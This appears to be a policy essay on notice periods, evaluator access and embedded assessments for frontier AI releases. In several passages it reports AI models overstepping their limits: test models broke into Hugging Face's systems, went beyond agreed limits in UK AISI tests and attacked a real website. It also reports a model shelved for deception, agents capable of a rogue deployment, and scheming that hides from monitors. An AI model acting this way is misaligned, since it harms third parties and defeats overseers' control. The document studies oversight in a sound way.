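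The margin has to start from the last version that evaluators fully tested. Critics of the medical-device rule have long complained that a chain of small differences can end in a device quite unlike the original. The same could happen with models. If a developer makes five updates and each improves a score by 4%, the total improvement is:

1.04⁵ − 1 ≈ 22%

None of those updates would exceed a 5% margin if the evaluator compared each one only with the version before it. But the second update would exceed the margin when compared with the last fully tested version, because two 4% increases compound to about 8%.

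An urgent security fix needs a different exemption. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, holding the fix for ten working days while evaluators study it would give them more time to exploit the flaw. The developer should be able to release the fix at once, notify evaluators the same day and let them test it afterwards. The exemption should cover only what the fix requires. Otherwise a company could combine a small repair with a much more capable model and call the whole package urgent.

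### Keeping the plan secret

A compulsory notice would worry developers more than a voluntary one, because they could not exclude an organisation they didn't trust. Several institutes, perhaps in different countries, would regularly receive launch dates that rivals and investors would pay for. An evaluator that works for several companies might also accidentally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who learned how a safety filter works could help attackers get round it.

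Agencies already handle such information routinely under both older waiting periods. Merger filings are exempt from public disclosure, though the agencies publish a notice when they end a wait early. The FDA generally keeps a pending device notification confidential if the manufacturer has kept its plans secret. For access to the model itself, Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which files, and permissions that let each evaluator see only what the job requires. These measures cannot prevent every leak, but a notice with few details would reveal little.

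After release, there is much less reason to keep the dates secret. The developer and the evaluator should each be free to publish when notice was given and when access began, so the public can check whether the developer followed the rule.

### When the time runs out

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even if the cause was a shortage of staff or computers. Companies could plan around a known date, and a slow agency couldn't hold up a useful product. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The developer would still have to publish CAISI's findings and could face liability for severe harm, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests that a missed deadline trigger a time-limited extension instead, or that Congress give CAISI enough money to keep up. A draft of an earlier House bill implied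 about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's current allocation. Khan expects expert salaries to be a bigger problem than computing costs.

If the default is delay, as it would be under an approval rule like MONITOR's, the evaluator gets the time it needs, but no developer can launch until the evaluator approves. If the rule sets no deadline, turmoil at the agency, such as CAISI's recent changes of director, could hold up every developer in the country. Officials could also delay a company they disliked without having to explain why.

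If the notice period ends before testing is finished, the developer could compromise with a restricted release, offering the model only to selected partners, or to everyone with the riskiest functions switched off, while testing continues. This works for a hosted model but not for open weights.

Even a rule that allows release by default needs a way to stop a model that evaluators find dangerous. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed in June that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration can for aircraft. But its later draft bill, which leaked in October, would make this difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would also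 have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. A court case could easily last longer than the notice period, so a drafter who wants judges to decide should also let them pause the launch during the case.

When the notice period ends, the default should probably be to allow release, with one extension that evaluators must justify in writing. Days that the developer wastes should not count toward the period, because otherwise a company could give evaluators a slow connection and wait for the deadline.

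### A model clause

A contract between a developer and an evaluator could put these choices together as follows:

Under the minimum notice period, the developer tells the evaluator about a planned release at least 20 working days before first outside use, and lists any training still to come. First outside use means first use by anyone except the developer's staff and people testing the model for safety under contract, whatever the model's name or price. For at least the last 10 of those days, the evaluator has access to the version the developer intends to release, with its safeguards, and a day counts only if the connection works at the agreed speed. If the developer makes an unplanned change after access begins, by retraining the model, weakening its safeguards or adding tools, the evaluator gets five working days with the changed version before outsiders can use it. A minor update needs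 five working days' notice but no access, provided it scores within the agreed margin of the last version the evaluator fully tested and its safeguards are no weaker. The developer can release an urgent security fix at once if it notifies the evaluator that day and gives access within one working day. The evaluator can extend the period once, by up to 20 working days, if it states a serious concern in writing. When the period ends, the developer can release the model. The evaluator keeps the plan secret until release, after which either side can publish the dates.

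Two real launches and the invented calendar from the first section show how this clause would work. The dates ignore public holidays.

| Case | What happened | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Code-named public trial of GPT-4.1 | Public use from Thu 3 April 2025; official launch on Mon 14 April | Notice by 6 March; access by 20 March |
| Partner preview of Claude Mythos | Partner use from Tue 7 April 2026 | Notice by 10 March; access by 24 March |
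| Late change of checkpoint | Final version arrives on Mon 19; launch on Tue 20 | Launch on Mon 26 at the earliest, or a week later if the developer had planned the change |

Whether the notice period covers the code-named trial depends on item 3. If the ten days of access had to come before the official launch instead, they would have begun on 31 March, and only three would have passed before the public got the model. Under item 3, OpenAI could still have run the trial without telling users whose model they were judging. It would only have had to tell the evaluator first.

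Anthropic could also have added 150 organisations to the partner preview on 2 June without another wait, provided they got the same version. Claude Fable 5 was a newer model with new filters, so it would have needed its own notice and ten days of access. If Anthropic finished those filters only on 2 June, it could have launched the model on 16 June at the earliest, instead of 9 June, and UK AISI would have had more time to try to complete its universal jailbreak.

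The late checkpoint shows a weakness in the clause. The developer waits only five working days if the last round of training was unplanned, but ten if it was planned, so it has a reason to call every change unplanned. Item 1 therefore requires a list of the remaining training. A developer that repeatedly says it urgently needs another round just before launch will be expected to explain why.

The clause also relies on the evaluator being independent. Anthropic's leaked draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The July U.S. House bill would instead require evaluators to have a government licence and provide evidence that they are independent of the industry. Under a contract, the evaluator's main remedy is to publish the dates. A legislature could add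 fines and restrict a developer that broke the rule to serving approved partners until the evaluator had received its missing days.

### The cost of waiting

Developers fear that waiting four weeks would put them behind competitors, since customers may sign contracts with a rival that launches first. A company that waits voluntarily also can't be sure that any other company will.

A law that bound every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. The delay would also usually be shorter than the notice period, because companies already spend time on their own tests, documentation and launch preparations. If these take seven working days after the near-final version is ready, ten working days of outside testing over the same period would delay the release by only three.

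OpenAI has recently shown that a leading developer can postpone a launch. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's own tests prompted the decision, so the case is weak evidence that the company would wait for outside evaluators, especially if its staff thought a model was ready. But the case does weaken the argument that a delay of a few weeks would ruin a company in OpenAI's position. A smaller developer with less money might find such a delay harder.

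The public pays for delay as well. A better model may help doctors, programmers and people who defend computer networks, and they lose those benefits for every extra day of testing. A simple calculation helps to show when the wait is worthwhile. Let *B* be the benefit lost per day, *d* the number of extra days, *p* the chance that the extra testing leads to a fix that would otherwise come too late, and *H* the harm that the fix prevents. Waiting is worthwhile if:

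*p* × *H* > *d* × *B*

If the wait adds ten days and has a 5% chance of leading to a fix that prevents a harm, preventing that harm must be worth more than 200 days of the model's benefits to justify the wait. A slightly better chatbot probably wouldn't meet this threshold, which is a good argument for exempting minor updates. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily justify the wait. Models that are very good at cybersecurity are harder to judge, because the same ability helps attackers and defenders. Giving defenders restricted access to these models during the wait could preserve much of the benefit. Nobody has good estimates of the chance that waiting leads to such a fix, but developers and evaluators could start to produce them by recording what each extra week of testing finds.

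### Developers abroad

A national rule might give foreign companies an advantage. If American developers had to wait and Chinese ones didn't, users could switch to Chinese models, and the American government would have delayed only the models it could test. Many Chinese models are open, so people could download them even if the government banned their sale.

A legislature could apply the rule to every company that sells in its market, as the EU does with its AI Act. That would cover foreign companies with American customers, but it wouldn't stop someone from downloading weights from a server abroad. The objection is right about such downloads, and only an international agreement would fully answer it.

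A notice period's disadvantage to a company would not grow with each release. If a company has a three-month lead and launches each model four weeks later than it otherwise would, its public lead falls to about two months and stays there. Its researchers can keep working during the wait, and its staff can use the new model. It would lose some revenue, which might slow later training a little. A government could reasonably decide to accept these losses only for the most dangerous models.

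### From notice to licence

Developers may worry most that a notice rule could gradually become a licensing requirement. Officials would already have the model, know its release date and have the power to extend the notice period. After the first serious accident, politicians would face pressure to require permission for releases, and a government might then deny permission to a company it disliked.

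A notice requirement has become an approval requirement before. Congress created the medical-device procedure in 1976 as a notice, and in 1990 it changed the law so that manufacturers had to wait for the FDA's decision. Some AI proposals openly follow the same path. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before they reached the market. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, officials would use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime that would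 in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Some people would welcome a notice period that turned into a licensing requirement. OpenAI once openly supported licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and a licence would guarantee that somebody decided whether a model was safe enough. But a drafter who wants only a notice period can make that change harder. The merger rule has lasted for half a century without becoming a general requirement for permission, though long investigations do lead some companies to abandon their deals. Its main protections are a clear deadline, a default that lets the deal proceed once the deadline passes, and a requirement that the government go to court to block it. An AI rule could copy all three, cap the number of extensions and require written reasons for each. Congress could still replace the rule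 with a licence later, but only by passing a new law.

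## Giving evaluators access earlier and keeping it open

A notice period that lets evaluators test a model in the week before launch protects people after release, but it comes too late to prevent harm before then. METR made this case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing just before sale suits cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

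METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than a launch. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff using it, but thieves can still take the weights if security is poor. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and at least to test for dangerous ones before many employees use it. METR still thought pre-release tests were probably necessary because they can, for example, stop customers from using a model for cybercrime.

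Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, went further in July 2026, writing in an X post that Axios quoted, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expected a smart misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests. A week before the Axios article, during safety testing, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught that problem, which arose much earlier in development.

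The breach is strong evidence that a model can do real damage before release, but Hobbhahn's claim is too broad because it doesn't fit misuse by customers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is far more dangerous once millions of strangers can use it. Apollo's emphasis isn't surprising, since it specialises in scheming, the risk for which the launch date matters least, and has been working to become an evaluator inside AI companies.

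METR's review of internal models at four companies in early 2026 found some danger, though less than Hobbhahn's statement might suggest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a tester whom METR placed inside Anthropic also found the models so bad at key steps that they could not yet do meaningful damage. These findings date from the spring, and by November two newer models had solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range.

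### How well each form of access survives a surprise launch

Evaluators can test checkpoints during training. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains when this would help. A scheming model escapes detection only if it hides its actions competently and testers can't make sense of its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may be worse at hiding its actions, or its reasoning may be easier to follow, so it could reveal something the final model conceals. If the scheming is well hidden from the start, testing earlier doesn't help.

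Evaluators who have followed a model through training already know roughly what it can do, so a surprise launch disrupts their work less. They will know much less about filters that the developer adds at the end, and they may have trouble publishing their findings. Under sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025, a snapshot never released to the public counts as a non-public model, and its outputs are confidential. An evaluator who found a problem in an October checkpoint could therefore need written permission to describe it, even after the finished model launched in November.

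Standing access means the evaluator's account stays open and the developer adds each important new version to it. If the tests are ready, the evaluator can begin within hours, so even three days' warning leaves time for one full run of the 27-hour test set in the earlier illustration. Standing access is probably the best protection against a surprise launch, at least for dangers the evaluator already knows how to test for. It works only if the contract requires the developer to add every version it intends to release, including previews and code-named models.

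Evaluators can also work inside the company, where they can question engineers, read training records and may hear early that a launch date has changed. But they may be there to study something else. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 during those weeks, while the METR team was studying how much AI sped up the company's research. METR also evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release. But giving one evaluator access doesn't help those outside the company, and UK AISI still missed Mythos 5.1.

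Periodic reviews follow their own calendar, so a surprise launch cannot cancel them, but they may miss the launch completely. METR finished the assessment for its first review on 16 March and published the review on 19 May, when Anthropic's partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks. METR's *Updates* shows a similar lag for Anthropic's own risk reports. METR reviewed the automated research section of the February report on 8 May and that of the August report on 5 November.

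These reviews can still change what a company does. For the February report, METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. METR staff have also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and another three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Repairing its monitoring makes a company safer whichever model it launches next, so this work doesn't go out of date with each checkpoint.

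If a developer tells nobody about a model before releasing it, external evaluators can test it only after release, and that testing offers no protection on the first day.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 both companies promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wanted outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it did, and to publish reasoned conclusions from evidence that it could not make public.

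The six METR employees also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

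OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors, each with a different task.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it assesses | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after any redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
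| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitoring | Its own findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A report on released models only |

METR will be able to sample checkpoints from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and read records of what the monitors flagged. It will choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

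*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but cannot demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will report which of its requests for more access OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

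Critics thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. When Apollo's team is contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

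None of the published terms at either company seems to guarantee evaluators any time with a model before its release. Transluce's terms are the most detailed. They specify how long its pilot with OpenAI lasts but don't mention releases, so OpenAI could release a model on the second day of the pilot without breaking the terms.

Terms that delay publication of findings could even work against evaluators. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such delays are normal in computer security and often wise. But if the problem is in an unreleased model, the evaluator may have to keep quiet while the developer launches it. A fairer contract would apply the delay to both sides, so that a developer that wants three weeks to fix a serious flaw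 also waits three weeks, or until it has fixed the flaw, to release the affected model.

The evaluators inside OpenAI have only just begun and have no results yet. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months would run until about mid-March if they began on the day of the announcement. METR has already published results from its work inside Anthropic. On 5 November it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team did about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

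However, readers can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a study of how to speed up AI research. METR was still free to share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

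### Goodwill, independence and scarce staff

Evaluators with continuous access still depend on the developer's permission, and may have more to lose than before. A team that annoys a company after a one-week test risks missing the next test, while a team halfway through a four-month project could lose the project, its equipment and its contacts. The right to publish refused requests helps because refusing then has some consequences for the developer, but the developer can still refuse.

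Evaluators may also become less independent over time. Those who share an office with a company's staff for months get to know them, and some will hope for a job there. Payment can affect independence too. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it can afford to refuse fees, but smaller evaluators may not be able to. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, and some decline.

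Goodfire's case is the most awkward because Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run shouldn't judge whether the resulting model is safe to release.

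There are also few places for embedded evaluators and few people to fill them, and training more evaluators takes much longer than giving them access. METR is embedded at Anthropic and is one of the four assessors at OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgements about both companies. Neither announcement names a government institute among the embedded teams. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

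Finally, even a year of testing checkpoints cannot replace testing the version that is released. UK AISI's two sets of results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest how much a late version can differ from an earlier one. Evaluators with continuous access will usually notice such a change sooner, but only if the developer gives them the late version.

### When the tests do damage

More testing also means more opportunities for accidents. Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, two of OpenAI's outside testers reported separate incidents.

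UK AISI began a cyber evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual activity, and staff stopped the tests and contained the problem within about an hour. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the agreed limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models. OpenAI (2026) described both Sol events on 4 August.

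The other tester, the security company Irregular, had meant to keep its tests off the internet, but a configuration error gave the models access. One attacked a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected third parties were told.

These incidents are a good argument against hurried testing. A team that has two days to build a test environment is more likely to leave a connection open than one that built it months earlier and has used it several times. Evaluators also need to be able to pause testing. A four-day pause is an inconvenience in a continuous programme, but it takes up 40% of a ten-day window. After the incidents, OpenAI planned to review how it handles requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. Stricter approval is sensible, but it will use up testing time if the developer and the evaluator leave it until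 the model arrives.

Permanent access also creates a security risk, since any outside account could be stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. If evaluators work on the developer's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, the developer doesn't have to send secrets elsewhere. The developer can also watch them work more easily.

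### Whether continuous access can replace a notice period

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest design for continuous scrutiny. It proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, and that they examine the whole company as well as its models. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect to do some of these audits, but the plan is useful whoever carries it out.

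They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. The paper's proposed baseline for all frontier AI is this level.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
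- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

By this standard, even a good one-week test of a model through an ordinary connection reaches AAL-1 at most. METR's work inside Anthropic, which included interviews and internal data, looks closer to AAL-2. Transluce's pilot, which covered selected models and evaluations, is probably between the two. Redactions don't necessarily lower the level, because the auditor has still seen the evidence, but they make the level harder for anyone else to confirm.

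Even an audit done at a high level can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They propose deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and automated monitoring for things that change quickly. A new release would also trigger its own review, so even the most ambitious plan for continuous access includes a check at launch, which needs some minimum amount of time.

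It could be shorter, though. Suppose an evaluator would normally need the ten working days of access in the model clause. With standing access and earlier checkpoints, it might need seven:

| Work on the near-final version | Working days without earlier access | Working days with standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and trial runs | 2 | 0 |
| Ability tests and reading transcripts | 3 | 2 |
| Tests of the final safeguards | 2 | 2 |
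| Report and the developer's response | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold. Early access moves preparation out of the final window, so the evaluator can concentrate on what has changed. It doesn't help much with testing safeguards the developer has only just finished, or shorten by much the time the developer needs to fix what the evaluator finds. It also saves time only if the new scores are close to those of the last checkpoint. If the scores jump, the evaluator should get the full ten days.

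A minimum period helps embedded evaluators too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An evaluator with full access but no say over the launch date may discover a serious problem the day before the model is released. If even a week is reserved before release, the developer has to hear the finding while it can still act on it.

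Seven days is still too long for a developer that wants to respond to a rival within three. With standing access, evaluators could finish one set of ability tests in those three days, and the developer could use the results to support a launch limited to partners under contract. The general public would have to wait until the full seven days had passed.
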